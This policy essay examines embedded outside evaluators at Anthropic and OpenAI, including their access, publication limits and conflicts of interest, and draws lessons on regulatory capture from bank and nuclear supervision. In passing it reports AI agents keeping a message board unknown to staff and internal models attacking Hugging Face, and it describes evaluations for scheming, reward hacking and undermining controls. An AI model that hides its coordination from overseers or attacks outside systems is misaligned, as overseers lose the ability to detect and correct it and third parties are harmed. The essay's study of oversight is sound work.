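Outside evaluators have had access to more than final checkpoints for some time. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked for scheming, deception and attempts to undermine oversight. METR designed its pilot on internal models to run periodically rather than be tied to releases. The British institute's findings on cheating showed that tests of finished models can be revealing too.

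Apollo is therefore right that outside evaluators need to start earlier and examine the lab as well as the model. Its claim that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee is harder to defend. Evaluators could test checkpoints and internal models from elsewhere if the lab sent them copies. Working inside the lab helps most with assessing procedures, because evaluators have to know that a procedure exists before they can ask whether it works. It probably also helps with assessing models that recognise when they are being tested, because the best check is to read transcripts of their ordinary work, which labs are reluctant to share externally.

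Employee-like access does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, either. The employees who handled OpenAI's outage in July did not know about the agents' message board. Apollo also had an interest in the argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

### Two pledges and an accord

Two labs had already promised employee-like access when Apollo published its argument on 29 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He wanted companies to slow down so that their work on risks could keep up.

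Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026) reported the pledge on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but his pledge did not give them a supervisor's power to require changes, nor did it name an authority to receive their incident reports.

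Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord was only "morally binding", with scope for federal legislation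 later.

The accord commits companies to less than the two chief executives had promised. Anthropic says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting anyone see its internal systems. OpenAI presented its placements as fulfilling the accord when it announced them in November. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

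### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table gives the main terms as the companies and evaluators have described them. Several placements concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One concerns reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Placement | Scope and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
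| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; six people, ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Other evaluators at Anthropic | Varies; Accenture tests models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less than METR has | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
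| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, after redaction, on released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, after redaction |
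| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings made public |

METR has the widest access. Its six people at Anthropic can use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR's older terms had included a veto. The company can still require narrow redactions, whereas it could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

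Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which knows more than most organizations about what an escaped agent can do.

Accenture was the first evaluator Anthropic named, on 18 September. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over the next five years. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISI's budget.

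Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer funding from a shared pool or the government, but that neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture has so many other clients that losing this contract would hardly threaten it. But it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and may want to keep selling services built around it, so a damaging report could hurt its own business.

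### How the OpenAI placements work

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, which helps protect its secrets. Small evaluation organisations have security problems too. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole an access key for public models, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

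Apollo has the broadest question of the four. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them or their successors. It will also check whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would detect it. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several related studies, so it knows the company's methods but also has existing ties to the people it will assess.

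Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

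If these rules had applied in May 2026 and an engineer who had seen the agents' first notes had wanted to tell Apollo, OpenAI would have learned of the approach before Apollo heard the details, unless the engineer was on the approved list. Apollo could then have searched the transcripts for the notes and published what it found, subject to redaction. Requiring confirmation seems reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and an outsider may misunderstand them. The company's involvement is much more worrying, since it may discourage the people who most need to talk in confidence. Nuclear plant workers, by contrast, can take a safety complaint to a resident inspector without their employer's approval.

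Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has a narrower task. It will review the tests OpenAI runs after the main part of training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI had to approve the Transluce staff involved and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. The staff can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

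Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report. It is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of OpenAI's governance.

The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At least one of the models it will see is internal-only, as were the models that attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour during its six weeks, it could tell the board committee but not the public. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that they would learn about risks from internal models. Under these terms, the public would still hear about such risks only from OpenAI or the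 victims.

METR will choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It also expects to assess OpenAI's internal monitoring again.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI says Goodfire's work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Finding faults for a company's engineers is useful, but the public learns only what Goodfire chooses or is allowed to publish.

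OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter because evaluators and labs recruit from the same small group of people. But these may not cover the largest conflicts. A cooling-off period usually applies to a person who changes jobs, and would do little about a lab that wanted to buy the whole evaluator. Mowshowitz mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

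OpenAI can ask an evaluator to delay publication. Software companies often make the same request after someone finds a security flaw, so that they can fix it before attackers learn about it. This reasoning also applies to a weakness in a lab's safeguards, but it applies less well to a finding that a model deceives its developers, which might take months to fix and which other labs would want to know about immediately.

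Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI, although the company will provide computing power, devices and desks. METR also refuses payment, but acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for model use.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Four days after Amodei's pledge became public, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay came out before METR's placement began, but most of its objections still apply.

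Gyges's most serious objection is that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some lab staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, or if their managers had that sort of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard.

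METR's funding has links to Anthropic too. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended that connection, but points to $10 million that METR received from a RAND Corporation programme Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof. Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth a lot of money, even though METR would never sell them.

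These links do not show that METR has softened any finding. It published an account of the Hugging Face attack that was embarrassing for OpenAI, and its November assessment of Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. But the November assessment is not a very demanding test of METR's independence, because its conclusion that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research agrees with Amodei's own argument for slowing down. A better test would be a finding that Anthropic had broken one of its safety commitments, or that it should delay a profitable model.

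Gyges is largely right about staffing. METR had about 35 employees in September, and Gyges believes that only a small fraction of them worked directly on evaluations. If METR's size has not changed much, its six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of the organisation. The New York Fed had roughly 20 people on a typical large bank, and they could consult many more colleagues. METR can probably grow, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But more funding will not quickly increase the number of people who understand frontier models and have no friends at a lab.

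Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and that METR's staff know it. Banks, by contrast, cannot opt out of supervision. Gyges mentions this almost as an afterthought, but it may be the most important of the objections. Choosing different people can address the problem of social ties, but even an evaluator with no social ties or investments would have to stay on good terms with a lab that could remove them.

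If Anthropic expelled METR, the departure would be news because Anthropic has told the public about the placement, and people would assume that METR had found something. This gives METR some protection against sudden expulsion, but less against gradual exclusion, such as Anthropic refusing to extend access to a new system or colleagues no longer inviting the evaluators to meetings.

Gyges also accuses Amodei of comparing METR with a bank supervisor in order to prevent real oversight. The evidence for that motive is weak. Amodei has since published an essay on principles for AI safety legislation, and Anthropic says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own accountability. But whatever the motive, the comparison is misleading, because METR can learn much of what a bank supervisor could but can only publish what it learns.

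### Do OpenAI's pilots keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI placements because the company allowed them voluntarily and chose credible evaluators. But he thinks they clearly fall short of what Altman promised, and he worries that OpenAI is backing away from the promise. Transluce agrees that the access falls short, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what outsiders are missing. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. After the Hugging Face attack, those messages would have been one of the best ways to find out who had noticed the agents' behaviour in May and why the warning went no further.

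OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Raw chains of thought, checkpoints from the middle of training and records of the largest training run are more than a government institute normally sees. A narrow question can also produce a firmer answer, especially in six weeks. But OpenAI agreed the questions in advance, and an employee's access is most useful because it lets people come across problems nobody thought to ask about. An evaluator assigned to alignment tests in June 2026 would have had no reason to look into an outage in shared software the following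 month.

It is too early to say whether the pilots are a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The criticism will look premature if evaluators can then read ordinary internal messages and talk to staff without approval. If they only get another six weeks with a fixed list of documents, that would suggest Mowshowitz was right to worry.

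### Whether governments see the findings

No government appears to have a right to see what these evaluators find. The reports go to the lab, and regulators read the same redacted version as the public. Transluce's full report goes to a committee of OpenAI's board. If a finding amounts to an incident that must be reported by law, the company is responsible for reporting it.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November assessment. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

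Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for the report in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something was not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. This fairly answers the commercial objection, provided the committee can keep the report confidential, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to six people from a nonprofit.

The British and American governments could ask labs to send them such reports as part of their access agreements, or could go further and have evaluators work on their behalf, as Anton Leicht has proposed. A government that does neither may know less about a lab than METR does, even if it has its own institute and a good relationship with the company.

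Still, the placements help officials know what to ask for, which was the gap Kwon and Casper found in existing powers. Byrne could ask for a specific report because METR had published a redacted version and disclosed that important evidence was missing. Once Transluce finishes its pilot, OpenAI's board committee will also have an unredacted report, and any regulator with the power to demand documents will know where to find it.

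## How close contact can capture the people doing the oversight

Embedded staff can learn a great deal about a company and still go easy on it. Capture can come through the hope of a job at the company, a shared outlook, dependence on information the company selects, or fear of losing access, and it seldom requires a bribe. The four arrangements are not equally exposed to these pressures.

Secondees from a lab have the strongest career incentive to favor it. An engineer on loan still works for the lab, and its managers will decide her pay when she returns. Inspectors and testers who hope to work at a lab have a similar but weaker incentive.

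Resident inspectors spend years beside the people they oversee, and the main danger is that they come to share those people's outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), law professor James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and argues that officials more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, look up to or know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff who were setting up a new federal consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the company's usual regulator, which kept a team on site.

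Kwak draws on experiments and workplace studies. Trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work, but only if they often shared shifts. An inspector with a desk at the company works in view of the company's staff instead of other inspectors. None of these studies involved regulators, though. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that cultural capture is very hard to prove, because any regulatory decision has several possible explanations.

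Evaluation institutes depend the most on information that labs select, because they see little besides the model a lab sends them. Their testers can be honest and still reach the conclusion the lab would like, as NRC staff did when Davis-Besse's owner showed them only the clean nozzles.

Independent evaluators have the most reason to fear losing access, because a lab can end or quietly narrow their placement. But a legal right to information does not entirely remove that fear, as the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs showed.

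### Beim's secret report

In 2009 William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to catch the financial crisis. Dudley gave him eight senior staff to help. According to the news organisation ProPublica, Beim could ask anyone any question, on the understanding that the results would stay secret.

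Beim interviewed dozens of employees and wrote a 27-page report. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers wanted consensus, and each layer of review softened the findings. Several people told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked less hard for problems and did not follow up forcefully. Specialists complained that the staff permanently assigned to a bank tried to control who else could get in. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

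Beim told ProPublica that Fed officials had noticed the risks building before the crisis and had given long presentations about them. None of those meetings ended with a proposal for what to do next. Supervisors at Davis-Besse and SVB also recorded signs of trouble without acting on them.

He attributed some of the deference to the ordinary wish to get on with people you see every day. In 1997 he had advised the New York Fed to monitor banks continuously rather than rely on a single year-end examination, which meant more contact with them. His 2009 report recommended hiring experts who would ask difficult questions, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities", and crediting staff in their appraisals for contradicting the boss.

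Beim says he never heard from Dudley about the report again. The New York Fed (2014) says it incorporated his recommendations into a reorganisation that began in 2011. That year a commission investigating the crisis released the report among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed.

Beim's witnesses were probably more candid because they were promised secrecy, but they were also explaining a disaster with hindsight. He did not compare the New York Fed with a supervisor that kept its staff out of the banks, so his report cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside them. In testimony to Congress, summarised in GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), he used the term "weak" capture, meaning that the New York Fed deferred to the banks and so did not strictly enforce its requirements. Kwak uses the same term for capture that reduces the benefits of regulation without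 eliminating them.

### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent 13 years helping banks comply with rules, joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011. She was the kind of outspoken expert Beim had recommended, and the Fed put her on its team at Goldman Sachs. She reported to a specialist manager, Johnathon Kim, and to Michael Silva, who headed the team and had helped Beim with his inquiry. Worried by what she saw, she bought a recorder and secretly taped about 46 hours of meetings.

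In January 2012 Goldman told the team about a deal with Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to show regulators it had enough capital. Goldman would hold some of the shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva said Goldman's fee was $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady", though the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the Fed did not have.

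Segarra found a clause in a Goldman deal that seemed to require the bank to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, the team did not pursue it. Afterwards, one examiner worried that asking so many questions might make Goldman less willing to volunteer information about such deals. The law already required Goldman to hand over anything the New York Fed asked for, but supervisors valued the bank's goodwill because they had to know about a deal before they could ask about it.

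Segarra's main assignment was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011. The issue was in the news because Goldman had advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while holding a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan. The Fed had told large banks in a guidance letter, SR 08-08, that they should have firm-wide programmes for managing such risks.

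A Goldman executive told Segarra that the bank had no single policy. After months and several requests, the bank sent hundreds of pages, according to ProPublica. Two of its six divisions had new policies dating from December 2011, and a third was still finishing its own. Morgan Stanley had one global policy with 20 examples. Segarra presented her findings to the specialists who covered other large banks. She and another examiner who was there say the group agreed with her.

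In May a colleague pointed out that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva then pressed Segarra to drop her conclusion. He asked why they could not say Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she submitted her findings. Silva fired her on 23 May, less than seven months after she started.

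The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra solely for her performance and "categorically rejects" the allegations about its integrity. It says senior staff took her concerns seriously, and points out that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. Kim had told her months before the dismissal that colleagues found her too abrasive, and she sometimes interrupts people in the recordings, but a former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that her claim was "just plain wrong".

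Dudley told senators in November 2014 that a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve had "fully vetted" Segarra's finding and concluded that Goldman did have a policy. That review makes it less likely that the New York Fed's team at Goldman was simply protecting the bank. But Segarra never appeared before the committee, and the New York Fed would not say whether the committee's members had seen her evidence. Dudley had also been a partner at Goldman before he joined the Fed.

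Segarra sued in October 2013 under a law that protects bank examiners who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation". Judge Abrams dismissed the case the following April in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). She held that SR 08-08 was advice without the force of law, so the statute would not protect Segarra even if her allegations were true. The judge did not decide whether Goldman had followed the guidance. Abrams had told both sides that her own husband, a lawyer, was advising Goldman, and neither asked her to step aside. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015).

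The case is weak evidence that Goldman captured anybody, because the dispute was partly about what counts as a policy and Silva's compromise was not absurd. The case is much better evidence of what Beim had described, a team softening a specialist's finding before it went any further. The ruling is also a warning for AI oversight, where most standards are still voluntary. Unless the law covered such reports, an official who reported that a lab had broken its own safety policy might have no more protection than Segarra did.

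### Does leniency pay?

Many people suspect that companies hire former officials to reward past leniency or in the hope of future favours, which economists call the quid-pro-quo hypothesis. The rival "regulatory schooling" hypothesis is that companies hire them for their skill, which is worth more when enforcement is strict. In 1930 the head of the agency that examined national banks expressed a similar view, calling its examiners' corps a "training school" for bankers.

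Suppose an inspector has found a serious problem and is tempted to leave it out of her report. Leaving it out pays if

p × G > q × L

Here p is how much leniency raises her chance of a job offer, G is how much more the job is worth to her than her best alternative, q is the chance that somebody finds out, and L is what she would then lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leniency raises an embedded official's chance of a job offer from the lab by 10 percentage points, and that the job is worth an extra $600,000 to her. Her expected gain is $60,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance of discovery, which would cost her $500,000, her expected loss is $25,000, so leniency pays. To change that, her employer would have to raise the chance of discovery above 12 per cent.

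The schooling hypothesis concerns p, because an inspector who leaves out a clever finding also hides her skill. If that lowers p from 10 points to 4, her expected gain drops to $24,000, and leniency no longer quite pays. If the company values skill more than favours, p is negative, and she loses by being lenient even if nobody ever finds out.

In AI, the financial gain from moving to a lab is probably larger, because labs pay so well, and the chance of being caught favouring one is probably smaller. Without an agreed measure of whether a model is safe, a reviewer would struggle to tell leniency from honest judgement. If a lab job were worth an extra $2 million and leniency raised an official's chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, the expected gain would be $200,000. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery and a $500,000 penalty, the expected loss would be only $10,000.

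Most inspectors presumably don't make this calculation, and many would report the problem whatever the result. Segarra had interviewed for jobs at Goldman at least three times, and that did not make her lenient. The formula also leaves out the other channels, which can affect people who would never accept a job at the company.

Officials who hope to work at a lab may look hard for flaws but ask for little to be done about them, because finding problems probably impresses a lab more than acting on them does. A lab would be glad to hire the government tester who found a way past its filters, but it has less reason to admire the official who used that finding to delay a launch by three months.

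### What bank examiners' careers show

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested the two hypotheses in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* by tracing the careers of federal and state bank regulators through a large sample of public CVs. They compared moves in and out of regulation with the number of enforcement actions in each state. If banks were rewarding leniency, more regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is light. Instead, more people left during periods of intense enforcement, and more people joined too, in even larger numbers.

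This is indirect evidence against a simple trade of leniency for jobs. The CVs show where people worked but not how they treated any particular bank, so an average for a whole state could hide individual favours. A crackdown might also make a former official's contacts, not just her skill, more valuable to a bank. The economist John Cochrane (2014) praised the study as "a good first step". Lucca worked at the New York Fed, whose own staff are among the officials under debate.

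In the same data, regulators left for the private sector in greater numbers during booms, and their spells in government were getting shorter, especially among the better educated. An AI institute has highly educated staff and tests an industry that is booming, so it may lose people just as they begin to understand the labs.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms' hiring of former regulators, using executives' employment histories from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. Investors evidently thought former regulators were valuable, but either expertise or favours could explain why. Shive and Forster think expertise is more likely, because firms seemed to hire these people when they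 needed to reduce risk.

Unlike the research above, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares examiners who judged the same banks. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed timetable, so neither the bank nor the examiners choose who comes next. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed.

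Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as the cause. State agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources also explained some of the gap. Officials seem to have been influenced more by a shared outlook than by the prospect of personal gain. A state official may sincerely believe that closing a struggling bank would hurt the town more than leaving it open. California, which is home to several frontier labs and taxes their employees, could face similar pressure, and so could Britain if it worried about losing Google DeepMind.

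The study compares agencies, not working arrangements, so it cannot show whether embedded staff are more lenient than visiting ones. Beyhaghi and colleagues provide evidence that examiners learn more when they are close to a bank, but this does little to show whether those examiners are also too lenient.

### A small world

There is less evidence of this sort on AI policy, and most of it concerns lawmaking rather than inspection. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting its agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine the management of information, and seven each the media and the high status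 of people in the industry.

These are the impressions of a small group, gathered two years before evaluators began working inside labs, and they do not measure how often capture happens. But two of the answers, information and status, are routes to capture that also matter for embedded staff. A government tester may have studied the papers of the researchers she now has to question, and may still hope they will think well of her work.

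Overseers and labs also hire from the same small pool of people. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI, as had Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, the year after the institute signed its first access agreement with the company. Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic while at the institute, and an oversight body that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a lab would struggle to do its job.

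A bank examiner who upsets one bank can apply to thousands of others, but there are only three to six frontier AI companies, so an evaluator who upsets one loses access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field. Labs compete for staff, though, so a rival might hire an evaluator who had exposed another company's mistakes. That would weaken the incentive to be lenient, but it would also create an incentive to be harsh on the rival's competitors.

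Many people who join institutes and evaluators already worry about AI. Kwak thinks a sense of mission may help explain why environmental regulators seem less captured than financial ones, because people who join an environmental agency usually want to protect the environment from polluters. The comparison works less well in AI, since many people at the labs, especially Anthropic, say they also joined out of concern about AI. Believing that AI is dangerous protects an evaluator from complacency about the technology, but an evaluator who shares a lab's view of the danger can come to trust its view of the remedy too.

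Social and financial ties strengthen this pull at the nonprofit evaluators, as Gyges argues about METR. The evaluators' managers also face a trade-off like the inspector's, except that they stand to lose future access rather than a future salary. METR might risk losing access over a serious finding, but it would probably compromise over a disputed phrase in a report.

### Too strict, or strict on somebody's orders

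An inspector can also fail by being too strict. People will blame her if she approves a launch and the model causes harm, but she loses nothing if she holds back a safe model, even though the lab loses money and its customers wait. Suppose approval carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost her $500,000. Avoiding that risk is worth $5,000 to her, so she may ask for a delay even if it costs the lab millions.

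Regulators can also learn less by being too strict. Bardach and Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that inspectors who enforce every rule to the letter make companies resentful, and that resentful companies share less and do only what the rules require. So the examiner who didn't want to discourage Goldman wasn't necessarily being timid. Much of what embedded staff could learn at a lab comes from casual conversation, and engineers will stop talking if every odd result brings a formal demand.

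Stricter oversight is not always better, even when inspectors are right about the risks. In a study by Correia and colleagues, banks with strict examiners cost the insurance fund less but also lent less during a crisis. In AI, regulators could mistakenly delay a model that finds security flaws or helps develop a medicine.

Political direction is more dangerous, because supervision depends on discretion, which officials can use to punish. Bowman accuses earlier bank supervisors of using reputational risk against lawful businesses they disliked. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 when, as Ball complained, nobody knew what standard a model had to meet. The administration may have had good security reasons, but outsiders could not check them. With inspectors inside every lab, a government would also know which training run or unreleased product a company most needed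 to keep.

Politicians can also push for leniency, as when Bowman reportedly took examiners off their assignments after banks complained. An inspector who fully resists the company's influence may still do what the president wants. A government has less control over independent evaluators because it does not employ them, but they depend more on the lab. Resident inspectors can risk annoying the lab as long as their superiors will support them.

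## Rotation, employment bans and other protections against capture

Bank and nuclear regulators have spent decades trying to keep their staff independent of the companies they oversee. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes Wills's list of their methods. A regulator can rotate supervisors between companies at least every five years, move their work off-site, and make them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised. It can compare several companies on one issue, divide supervision among overlapping agencies, or ask another organisation to review its work. It can also hire people with varied outlooks and appoint a devil's advocate. Regulators also commonly ban staff from owning shares in the companies and limit social contact.

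Between 2017 and 2024, GAO published four reports on how the three federal bank regulators used these protections. It sorts them by purpose. Some give a company less to gain from winning over any one official, by having other people check or share that official's decisions. Others limit what the company can offer, such as a job. The rest try to build a culture of independence. GAO mostly tested whether the agencies had good procedures and followed them, which is easier to establish than whether the procedures improved supervision.

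### How the NRC arrived at seven years

A resident inspector can stay at one nuclear plant for up to seven years. Rotation mainly protects against cultural capture, because inspectors have less time to adopt the plant's outlook and their replacements see the plant afresh.

The NRC at first limited inspectors to three years at one site, and raised the limit to five in 1981. It did not enforce the new limit, because it feared that many inspectors would resign rather than move. In November 1983 GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* recommended encouraging moves without requiring them. The NRC agreed and dropped the fixed limit, but in 1988 it made five years the "desired maximum".

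GAO's main argument was about residents' experience. Plants had no standard design, and most of the residents GAO interviewed had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at theirs. Some said that after a couple of years, they began to see that the isolated faults they had noticed early on formed patterns that pointed to deeper problems. The residents at Davis-Besse later failed to recognize the pattern in the many isolated faults at their plant.

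Mortgage rates were high, and the NRC estimated that each move would also cost an inspector an average of $7,700 beyond what the government reimbursed. It asked Congress for permission to pay more, and Congress told it to study the problem first. GAO worried that the most experienced inspectors would leave. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17 per cent of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, up from 3.5 per cent the year before. Those inspectors faced a first posting rather than a rotation, but four former inspectors told GAO they had quit to avoid moving.

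There was little evidence that long postings did harm. The NRC had not found inspectors' objectivity to be a significant problem, though GAO noted that the agency had limited ways to test it. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator knew of no case of lost objectivity. That is weak reassurance, because colleagues who share an outlook are unlikely to notice it.

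The NRC's manual from the 1980s shows how hard it is to judge an inspector's objectivity. The NRC sensibly told supervisors to look at whether an inspector independently checked what the company said, and whether his language was biased for or against it. But it also counted general agreement with regional managers about how serious an event was, and support for management's final decisions, as signs of objectivity. An inspector who insisted in 1999 that the leak at Davis-Besse was dangerous would have done badly on both of these last two measures.

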